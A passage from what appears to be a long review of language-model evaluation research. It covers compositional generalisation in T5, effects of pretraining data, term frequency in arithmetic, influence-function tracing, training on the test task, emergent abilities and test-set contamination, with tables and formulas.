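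The original interpretation of the 83% still doesn't hold, because that score depended on familiarity with the words from pretraining. The results with strings indicate that T5 did better with words it knew, but they give no sign that it needed to have seen "hedgehog" as an object.

With randomly initialised embeddings, by contrast, accuracy was 79% in the training role and 37% in a new one. T5 had learned its training examples perfectly, and it could produce the new tokens, since about 97% of its answers to the word gaps contained at least one. To test whether pretraining was responsible, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller T5, varying the amount of pretraining text.

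| Pretraining tokens | New role | Training role |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 90.2 |
| 1 million (Wikipedia) | 79.1 | 83.4 |
| 50 million (Wikipedia) | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| 100 million (Wikipedia) | 91.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 billion (Wikipedia) | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| 1 trillion (C4) | 32.6 | 80.2 |

The first row shows that a new embedding is not a handicap in itself. But in a network without pretraining, every embedding is new. In a pretrained T5, 21 untrained embeddings sit alongside thousands already trained on a trillion tokens, and this mismatch might cause the failure. Initialising the new embeddings to the average of the existing ones was meant to reduce the mismatch, but the results were even worse.

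Accuracy also did not fall steadily as pretraining increased. It recovered at 100 million tokens, and the large difference between the two roles appears only in the last row, where both the corpus and the amount of text change. Across all runs, the correlation between the amount of pretraining text and the score on all the gaps was only −0.29 (p = 0.07).

Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the method to suit the question. Letter strings resemble the unknown words in a model's ordinary input and the made-up words in experiments with people. It is unclear what a new embedding would correspond to in a person. The string scores are therefore the better guide to how T5 handles unfamiliar words, while the embedding scores are mainly evidence that T5 does not apply one rule to every noun regardless of how the noun is represented.

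Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, extended the letter-string experiment to SCAN, an older test of compositional generalisation, and to GeoQuery, a collection of questions about geography. Accuracy dropped sharply for the two pretrained models, T5 and BART, but not for the networks trained from scratch. This is expected, because an English word is as new as an invented one to a network without pretraining. Using letter strings also changed how the six systems ranked. The rank correlation between the original and modified versions was about 0.6 for COGS and under 0.3 for SCAN, compared with an average of 0.76 between runs of the same test with different seeds.

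Later studies used similar controls. In *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI*, Fu and Frank (2024) used made-up data to rule out leakage in a sentence-inference test, and found that the task remained hard for Meta's Llama. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found that the accuracy of image–text models like CLIP on synthetic data fell steadily as the tested combinations went from fully seen in training to fully unseen.

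### Pretraining on code and on other languages

If T5's gain came only from having seen the test words, pretraining on text without those words should not help. Orhan (2021) had already tested something close to this on COGS and SCAN in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*. In SCAN, a system turns simple English commands into sequences of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In SCAN's "add jump" version, the training data contains "jump" only as a standalone command, and the test uses it inside longer commands.

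| Model | Pretraining data | COGS | SCAN, "add jump" | SCAN, average of seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | None | 32.3 | 0.0 | 43.3 |
| T5 | Mainly English web pages | 83.3 | 93.6 | 65.2 |
| mT5 | 101 languages, less than 5% English | 83.4 | 9.7 | 56.1 |
| CodeT5 | Mainly program code | 82.6 | 5.2 | 66.4 |
| ProtT5 | Protein sequences | 16.1 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| Translation model | None | 62.7 | 2.9 | 59.4 |
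| Translation model | German and French | 83.4 | 62.7 | 70.6 |

On COGS, pretraining on German and French or mainly on program code worked as well as pretraining on English. Exposure to the English test words therefore cannot explain the whole gain from pretraining. These models did have some exposure to the vocabulary, because CodeT5's training data included some natural language, and German and French texts contain names and words that also occur in English. But it is very unlikely that they had learned it as well as T5 had.

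The near-identical scores on COGS do not show that English exposure adds nothing, because the benchmark leaves little room for differences between the successful models. A system that gets every word gap right and every structural gap wrong would score 18/21, or 85.7%, and all the successful models in the table score close to this. T5's scores of 96.3% on the word gaps and 83.3% overall imply only about 5% on the structural ones. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argue in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* that no present-day model makes progress on one of the hard COGS tasks, and that the reason is the task itself.

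On the "add jump" test, T5 scored more than 80 points higher than mT5 or CodeT5, which suggests that English text matters a good deal. But the German–French model reached 63%, so a model can make considerable progress without pretraining on English. Pretraining on English is evidently not enough to solve the test either, since Sun and colleagues found that BART, which is also pretrained on English, scored 0.4% where T5 scored 95%.

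Orhan takes the poor result for proteins as a sign that the pretraining data must resemble the task to some degree. This is plausible, but the protein model's vocabulary was also useless for English, so Orhan replaced it and trained all the word embeddings from scratch during fine-tuning. Given the results of Kim and colleagues with new embeddings, it is hard to know how much of the failure was due to pretraining on proteins.

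The gain from pretraining also depends on the network. On COGS, T5 and the smaller translation model both reached 83% with pretraining, but T5 gained 51 points and the translation model 21, because T5 did much worse when trained from scratch. A version of T5 with 3 billion weights scored 15.5% from scratch and 84.1% with pretraining. Pretraining may help here partly by making a large network trainable on a small data set.

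Changes to the algorithm can produce some of the same gains. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) reports that a standard network able to copy words from input to output solved most of the COGS tests of nouns in new roles, though it did worse on verbs. The fine-tuning data matters too. The COGS training set contains many other nouns in both roles, so a network can learn from them to treat nouns as interchangeable. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) reports that accuracy fell when the training set contained fewer of these other nouns and fewer uses of them.

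Later work supports Orhan's view that pretraining teaches something more general than vocabulary. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that briefly training language models on abstract, structured data improved their later pretraining on language, code and mathematics, although the abstract data had no meaningful words to memorise.

### Frequent and rare numbers in arithmetic

The same method of arithmetic works for every number, familiar or not. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models are nevertheless better at arithmetic with numbers that are common in their pretraining text. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and two smaller models from EleutherAI, a research group that had published the training corpus, the Pile.

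Their procedure for multiplication was as follows:

1. Count how often each number below 100 appears in the Pile.
2. Ask the model to multiply that number by each number from 1 to 50, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Repeat with five random choices of examples and average the accuracy.
3. Rank the numbers by frequency and compute the performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

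For example, 24 is more common in the Pile than 23. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23, averaged over the same second numbers. The table gives GPT-J's overall results, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Worked examples | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
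| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Years to months | 16 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5 | 38.8 |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6 | 0.0 |

For the two conversion tasks, Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the number appeared within five words of the unit, as in "3 decades". Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and the gap vanished once the model had mastered this. A model that answers everything correctly has a gap of zero, so gaps from tasks with different accuracy are hard to compare. The figures also come from small models from 2021 and do not show how well today's models multiply.

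Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for sums in forms such as "48 + 76 =" and found few, which they took as evidence against memorisation. Razeghi and colleagues consider such checks too narrow, because even the frequency of a single number, in any context, was related to accuracy.

### Whether the correlation shows memorising

The gap is good evidence that GPT-J did not apply one reliable procedure to all numbers. It is much weaker evidence that the model had memorised answers. There are at least three explanations:

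- **Recall.** The corpus may contain more products of 24 than of 23, and the model may repeat them. The gap rose to 89.9 points when the researchers counted how often the first number occurred close to the correct answer, which fits this explanation.
- **Better representations.** The model may use the same method for both numbers but carry it out more reliably with 24, because more text has trained its representation of that number. T5's trouble with unfamiliar strings, even in familiar roles, looks similar.
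- **Easier numbers.** Round numbers such as 20 and 50 are both common in text and easy to multiply. Small products are easy too, and probably appear in text more often than large ones, so the higher figure of 89.9 does not rule this out.

Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not making a causal claim and may not have eliminated every confounder. They suggest that a gap of zero may be necessary, but not sufficient, for calling a model's performance reasoning. Whether it is necessary is debatable, since people also make more mistakes with unfamiliar numbers even when they use a general method.

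*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models of different sizes that all trained on the Pile in the same order, with saved checkpoints. Repeating the arithmetic test on these models showed that accuracy correlates with frequency only in the larger ones, and that the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers widens during training. This rules out differences in network design or corpus as the cause, but not differences in the difficulty of the numbers, because the gap would also widen if a model learned to multiply by easy numbers first. Separating the effects of frequency and difficulty would require changing the frequencies, for instance by training a model on text where 23 is more common than 24.

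### Factual questions and reasoning questions

Recall may matter more for some tasks than for others. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared four tasks using Pythia models. For each task they collected pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its answer. They then estimated from the Pile how likely the answer phrase is to accompany the question phrase:

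P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both / occurrences of the question phrase.

They measure memorisation as the rank correlation between these probabilities and those the model assigns to the same answer phrases. The correlation is high when the model assigns higher probabilities to answers that the corpus pairs more often with the question.

On TriviaQA, the correlation exceeded 0.35 for three-word phrases and rose with model size. It was weaker on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and fell as models grew. For translation and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorisation for factual questions and more on generalisation for reasoning.

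The TriviaQA result is convincing, since answering trivia requires having come across the fact. The GSM8K result is much weaker evidence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so a lack of correlation counts as generalisation even when the model's answers are mostly wrong. The result therefore does not show how a capable model solves these problems. Their translation result is more informative, because the larger models could translate and produced many phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile. Even there, translation scores were higher for languages with more relevant phrase pairs in the corpus, though a model can learn a skill from text without reproducing that text.

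### Tracing an answer to documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They chose types of problem on which a model scored at least 80%: two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving simple equations. For each model, they took 40 such questions and 40 factual ones, and estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had contributed to the model's answers.

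The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, pretrain the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. In simplified notation, for a document d and an answer a,

influence(d, a) = ∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d).

The gradient ∇log p(d) is the direction training on the document pushes the weights, and ∇log p(a) is the direction that makes the answer more probable. If the two directions agree, training on the document made the answer more probable. Suppose a model has only two weights and the answer's gradient is (2, 0). Document A pushes the weights by (3, 1) and document B by (−1, 4). Leaving H aside, A's influence is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6 and B's is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 4 = −2, so A made the answer more likely and B made it less likely. The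 matrix H describes how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change in each direction, and its inverse shrinks the pushes that meet the most resistance.

Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents.

| Questions | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7% | 0% |

The larger model's lower factual figure probably reflects the more obscure questions it was given, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. The answers to the reasoning questions were not simply missing from the 5 million documents. A search of part of the collection found documents with steps of the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents were not among the most influential.

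Instead, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For slopes, they included a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document showing how to calculate a slope was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, while most factual questions depended on different documents. Code was heavily over-represented among the influential documents for reasoning, which fits Orhan's finding that pretraining on code helps with other tasks. But it was also over-represented among the documents that made the answers less likely.

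This is the best evidence here that a model can draw a method from its corpus and apply it to new numbers. It is compatible with the frequency gap in GPT-J, a weaker model that got most multiplications wrong. Even a model that uses a general method could apply it less reliably to rare numbers. The evidence also does not show that the ability comes from the algorithm rather than the corpus. If the model learned to calculate slopes from documents that explain slopes, a model trained without them might do worse. Ruis and colleagues also say that contamination remains a problem and that models may retrieve answers in other cases.

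The estimates have several weaknesses. H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so the researchers had to approximate it. They treated the layers as independent and left out the attention layers, which move information between words. They also ignored the influence of fine-tuning data. The 5 million documents are a small sample of the corpus, so the sample could have missed a few rare but very influential documents containing the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and they point to the consistent pattern across questions. However, some of that consistency came from the layout of the working in the documents rather than from the procedure itself.

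A high influence score also does not guarantee that removing the document would change much. Ruis and colleagues checked their method by removing influential examples from fine-tuning data and training again, and accuracy fell more than when they removed examples at random. But they could not do this for pretraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Coalson and colleagues of toxic text from a small Pythia model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%, partly because common function words and isolated odd tokens had raised the scores of harmless documents. Shared words and tokens could also affect the rankings for arithmetic. A list of documents that seem to teach a procedure is therefore a hypothesis about what the model learned from them, and the direct test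 is to train models with and without those documents.

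## Newer and older models on MMLU and GSM8K

A pretraining corpus can contain thousands of exercises of the same kind as a test, such as questions with lettered answers. Learning from them is called training on the test task. It differs from contamination because the model need not have seen any of the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and argue that the practice accounts for most of the lead that models from 2024 had over earlier ones on MMLU and GSM8K.

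### The two benchmarks

MMLU, from 2020, has 14,042 test questions in subjects such as law, medicine and history. The prompt usually contains five solved questions and then a new one with four options, A to D, and the model has to pick a letter. Guessing scores 25%. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that heads of technology companies quote their MMLU scores to shareholders.

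GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. A typical problem might be to work out how many rolls a baker has left after filling 6 trays with 8 rolls each and selling 30. The prompt again contains five solved examples. The model writes out its working, and a program checks only the final number, so guessing scores about zero.

### Comparing models at equal computation

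Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They chose models whose technical reports did not mention fine-tuning and did give the number of training tokens. From that number they estimated pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the two used roughly equal training compute.

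They divided the models at November 2023 because around then developers began to describe practices that could amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen 1.5 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their corpus to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the mixture of text for Gemma and Llama 3 based on benchmark results, which can favour test-like text even if no one adds it deliberately.

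To compare the two groups, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy and C its pretraining compute.
- r is the score from guessing.
- cₑ is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above guessing. Below it, the first term is zero.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C.
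- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older models with the same compute.
- ε is the part of the score that the other terms leave unexplained.

With invented values of r = 25, α = 20, cₑ = 22 and θ = 7, and logarithms to base 10, an older model trained with 10²³ operations should score 25 + 20 × (23 − 22) = 45, and a newer one 52. The equation adds the same θ at every level of compute, so it cannot show whether the newer models' lead grows or shrinks as compute increases. Models from one family share much of their data and design, so the researchers treated each family as a single group when they calculated standard errors.

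The estimated lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, and both were statistically significant.

### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Most developers had not published their training data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could not search it to find out how much task practice each model had had. Instead, they gave every model the same additional practice. For MMLU, they fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Each model went through the data three times.

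After the fine-tuning, the newer models' lead disappeared. On MMLU, θ fell to −0.5 points, and on GSM8K it was also small and not significant. Older models had gained far more, and some rose from chance-level scores to well above chance. Results were similar with the dividing line at September 2023 or January 2024, and with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

Splitting the models by language instead of date gave a similar result. Models trained on both English and Chinese outscored those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this lead also disappeared after fine-tuning. The two splits overlap, but several of the English–Chinese models date from before November 2023.

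Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at any given amount of compute, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, with one moving 21 places, and an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking.

### Recreating the gap in older models

If practice on the task explains the newer models' lead, older models given that practice should gain a similar lead over those without it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept one copy of each older model unchanged as a control and fine-tuned another for a single pass through the task data. They did this only for models with at least as much compute as the smallest newer one. The fine-tuned copies outperformed the controls by slightly more than newer models had outperformed older ones. The researchers expected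 this larger gap because every fine-tuned copy had practised the task, while some of the newer models may not have. They then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, and the difference between them disappeared.

A classifier that used only compute and accuracy to tell older models from newer ones was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. After the older models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, it was right only about 52% of the time on either benchmark.

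The second experiment changed the format of the tests without changing the models. Researchers usually score ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities of the answers, without listing the options in the prompt. OpenAI scored many of GPT-3's tests this way, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it a cloze evaluation. They rewrote ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in MMLU's format, with lettered options, and rewrote MMLU as a cloze evaluation.

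| Test | Cloze | Lettered options | Lettered options, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | No significant lead | Large lead for newer models | No significant lead |
| HellaSwag | No significant lead | Large lead for newer models | No significant lead |
| MMLU | No significant lead | Lead of 7.3 points | No significant lead |

Memorised test items are a poor explanation for this pattern. The first two columns use the same questions and answers. A model that had memorised an ARC question with its answer should assign that answer a higher probability in the cloze version too, so contamination should have given newer models a lead in both columns. The newer models were better at matching an answer to its letter and replying with that letter. Small models are often bad at this, and many tend to answer "A" whatever the question.

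Copies of the tests that already had lettered options could still help models more in one format than the other. But such copies would have to exist for all three tests, and they would not easily explain the last column, where the older models caught up by practising on other questions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that the training set supplied with MMLU consists largely of reading comprehension, whereas the test asks for knowledge. They were criticising the data, but their point strengthens the case for format, because older models are unlikely to have learned much law or medicine from reading exercises.

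The cloze experiment can't be run on GSM8K, which has no lettered options to remove. The gap between newer and older models on GSM8K closed after training on other mathematics problems, which fits the same explanation, but the cloze results don't show whether newer models had memorised GSM8K items. Tests with new problems in the same style, such as GSM1k, address that more directly.

### Whether fine-tuning hides real differences

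Enough fine-tuning might make any two models perform alike. Raffel and colleagues had found a similar effect in English–French translation, where the training set was so large that pretraining hardly mattered. If newer models had learned more from the same amount of computation, fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems might hide the difference.

The control-and-treatment experiment shows that training on task data is enough to create a gap of about the observed size, and that the adjustment can remove a gap created this way. But this was an easy case, because the treated models had been trained on the same data that the researchers later used for the adjustment. No group in the experiment had a known advantage of another kind, so the experiment cannot show that the adjustment would leave such an advantage intact.

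More reassuringly, models with more pretraining compute still scored higher after fine-tuning. The cloze version of MMLU removes the gap between newer and older models without any fine-tuning, which leaves little room to object that fine-tuning closes the gap by teaching more than the format. That objection is stronger for GSM8K, where fine-tuning may also teach the arithmetic.

The non-significant result for GSM8K is also less precise than the one for MMLU. In a slightly different regression, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the remaining lead as −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). A 95% interval would thus run from about −2 to 1 on MMLU and from about −6 to 6 on GSM8K, so the GSM8K data are compatible with a real lead of 6 points, almost a third of the original one.

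The choice of learning rate could have favoured the older models. Fine-tuning at the usual rate made several models worse, and the ones named, including Llama 3 and Gemma 7B, were all newer. The researchers used a lower rate for the models that got worse. They also gave every newer model the best of five learning rates on MMLU while leaving the older models unchanged, and θ moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

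They also tried the adjustment on five harder benchmarks, using the models they had already fine-tuned for MMLU and GSM8K. Before fine-tuning, newer models scored higher than older ones on all five.

| Benchmark | Content | Share of the lead removed | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Nearly all | Not significant |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | Nearly all | Not significant |
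| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 40% | Not significant |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition problems | 33% | Significant |
| MMLU Pro | A harder MMLU with ten options | 19% | Significant |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their training data did not match the last two tests well enough. Most of their multiple-choice questions had four options, so the models had been trained to answer A to D but not E to J. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. But two thirds of that lead persisted, and the newer models may simply be better at hard questions.

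This exposes a weakness in the method, because an evaluator can credit a lead to task practice whether or not it disappears after fine-tuning. If the lead remains, the evaluator can say that the practice data were not relevant enough. The adjustment tests the hypothesis only if the evaluator decides in advance which data count as sufficient.

### The causal assumptions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out their causal claim as a diagram. A model's date (N) affects its compute (C) and the amount of task practice it had (T), compute may also affect practice, and all three affect accuracy (A). Nobody can observe T directly. Fine-tuning is meant to set it to the same value t for every model, so that any lead left over must come from something else about newer models. In simplified form, accuracy is

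A = f(C) + ψN + γT + noise,

where ψ is the part of the newer models' lead that does not come from practice, and γ is the effect of practice. The argument needs at least three assumptions.

The first is that fine-tuning on the task after pretraining has much the same effect as exposure to it during pretraining. The classifier could not separate fine-tuned older models from newer ones, which supports this, but it used only compute and accuracy.

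The second is that practice saturates. Some newer models start with a lot of practice and receive more, so they end up level with the others only if further practice stops helping. The older models did catch up, which is some evidence for saturation.

The equation's third assumption, which gets less attention, is that the effects of date and task practice add without interacting. This would be wrong if newer models had learned from their corpus in a way that mattered a great deal in a five-example prompt but much less after thousands of examples. Their lead would then vanish after fine-tuning even though task practice had not produced it. The cloze results count against this possibility for MMLU, but it remains open for GSM8K.

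Comparing models at equal training compute also leaves out progress in making models more efficient to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights does about as well as Llama 2 with 70 billion after a similar amount of training, but takes far less computation to run. Standard estimates of how to divide training compute between model size and text imply that such a small model, trained on so much text, should do somewhat worse. Since it does about as well, there may have been a modest improvement in how developers train models.

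### Later tests of the adjustment

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) applied the same idea far more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average tau between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%.

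The rankings should have agreed less if fine-tuning had wiped out the real differences between models and left only noise. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each base model predicted fresh text from 2025 before fine-tuning. The models' ranking on this measure closely matched their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so the fine-tuned scores reflect something already present in the pretrained models.

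Much of what the adjusted scores measure may be scale. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the main factor behind the adjusted scores rose with pretraining compute. A method could rank a large model above a small one on every benchmark and still hide differences between models with equal compute, which are the differences the comparison by date examined. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as not helping more than a fifth of the models.

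Wang and Heckel raise the more practical objection that the adjusted score depends on the practice data. They fine-tuned the same small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of mathematical reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection.

Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely:

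1. Train the model on one solved example, so that it learns what form the answer should take.
2. Let it answer each test question many times, and reward the answers that agree with its own most common answer. This step uses the test questions but not their solutions.
3. Score the model on the benchmark.

Changing the solved example moved the MATH500 score by less than one point. Training on test questions could inflate scores, so Wang and Heckel also trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

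On MATH500, a Llama model with 3 billion weights rose from 0.6% to 40.5% with this method. A version that other researchers had already trained for reasoning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, so its lead shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. The unadjusted scores come from earlier papers, whose evaluation set-ups may have differed. It is also debatable how much of the rise is familiarity rather than learning, but a model that sees one solution can't have learned much mathematics from it.

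Models trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead after the same treatment. This shows that an adjustment can leave some differences from training in place, evidence that the control-and-treatment experiment lacked. The method has limits. It does not suit programming tasks, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness, and on a medical benchmark, a model that skipped the first step learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

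### Private task data and models since 2024

All these methods require access to the model, and the original method also requires suitable practice data. If no developer has such data either, there is little to correct. Correction is difficult when a developer pays specialists to write thousands of problems like those in a test and keeps them private. An evaluator cannot give rival models the same practice, so a remaining lead could come from the private exercises or from a better model. Zhang and colleagues add that many benchmarks no longer come with a training set, and that some companies do not make it easy to fine-tune their models.

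In the Max Planck essay, Hardt defends the adjustment by comparing models to students. Someone choosing between a weaker student who prepared well for an exam and a stronger one who prepared less may well prefer the stronger one, and should then adjust the scores for preparation. This makes sense for a company that will fine-tune the model anyway. A person who uses the model as it comes benefits from its preparation, so the unadjusted score is more useful to them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as misconduct.

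The newest of the study's 56 models dates from June 2024, so the study does not measure later progress. GSM8K has also become too easy to separate current models. *VeRA* (2026) reports that all 16 models it tested scored highly on the benchmark and did about as well on fresh versions of its problems. *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks later gains in computing efficiency, but it counts better data as one source of those gains, so its figures don't separate task practice from other improvements.

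Training and tests are still linked. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, describes popular benchmarks as reflecting how developers were training models at the time, from chat in 2022 to knowledge work by agents now. If developers train for the tasks in the tests, differences in how much models were trained on those tasks will keep affecting the scores.

### Emergent abilities

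The older models' MMLU scores also change suddenly with scale. They are little better than guessing up to about 10²² operations, then climb steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported similar jumps on many tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. An ability is emergent in this sense if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. The claim caused some alarm because harmful abilities might appear just as unexpectedly.

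In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one right with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
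|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The first column rises steadily, but a researcher who looks only at the second would see almost nothing and then a leap. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can hide gradual progress too, because a model gets no credit until the right option becomes the most probable. Schaeffer and colleagues recommended continuous metrics such as the Brier score, which for one question is

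Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²,

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to option k, and yₖ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored MMLU with the Brier score and still found a sharp improvement between 10²² and 10²³ operations. The same happened with ARC and HellaSwag when the options had letters. The cloze versions of ARC and HellaSwag showed no jump, even when scored by accuracy. On these tests, the jump seems to occur mainly because unpractised models only start to handle lettered options at that scale.

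Next, they fine-tuned the older models on multiple-choice questions and tested them along the way. Before fine-tuning, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. After 64,000 examples, the rise began at 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million. A straight line relating accuracy to log C explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after. The trend on GSM8K was similar.

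The three accounts credit different causes:

| Account | Source of the jump | Cause credited |
|---|---|---|
| Wei, Tay and colleagues | Greater scale | A larger network and more pretraining |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | A metric that gives no credit for partial progress | Evaluation set-up |
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Too little practice at the task in smaller models | Training data, together with the format of the test |

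These explanations are not exclusive. The Brier results cover only multiple-choice tests, so the metric may well contribute to the jump on GSM8K, where one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. The fine-tuning experiment also does not refute the original observation. Models that had little practice did go from guessing to useful scores over a narrow range of compute, and their developers could not have predicted this from the scores of smaller models. Fine-tuning the small models first would have revealed the trend with less than a tenth of the compute, but only to someone who already knew which task to test and had the data to train on it.

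## Copies and paraphrases of test items in the training data

Contamination is the most direct way a training corpus can raise a test score. OpenAI could only compare GPT-3's scores on items with and without matching text in the training data. Researchers have since measured the effect by adding test items to the training data of smaller models. Others have searched a published corpus for test problems restated in different words, and found that the usual filters miss nearly all of them.

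### Adding copies of MATH to a pretraining corpus

MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics with 5,000 test problems, each with a written solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million weights on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test set. Each model trained on 20 tokens per weight, which the Chinchilla rule recommends for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The largest model therefore trained on about 6.9 billion tokens. One copy of the test set has 1.4 million tokens, or about 0.02% of that total.

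With up to ten copies, scores stayed close to those of clean models. At around 100 copies, or 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to nearly the maximum because the models were reciting the copied text. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, no model scored above 0.04%. But models this small cannot solve competition problems anyway, so the experiment does not show how copies affect a model that already has some mathematical ability.

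A single copy did not raise the score, but it did lower the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text of the solutions. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R)),

where C is pretraining compute and E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.035 with 316. In terms of the probability given to each correct token, this is a rise from about 3% to 97% (as a geometric average). Almost all the models that had trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594. If the curve is right, no amount of computation spent on the clean corpus could match the effect of one copy.

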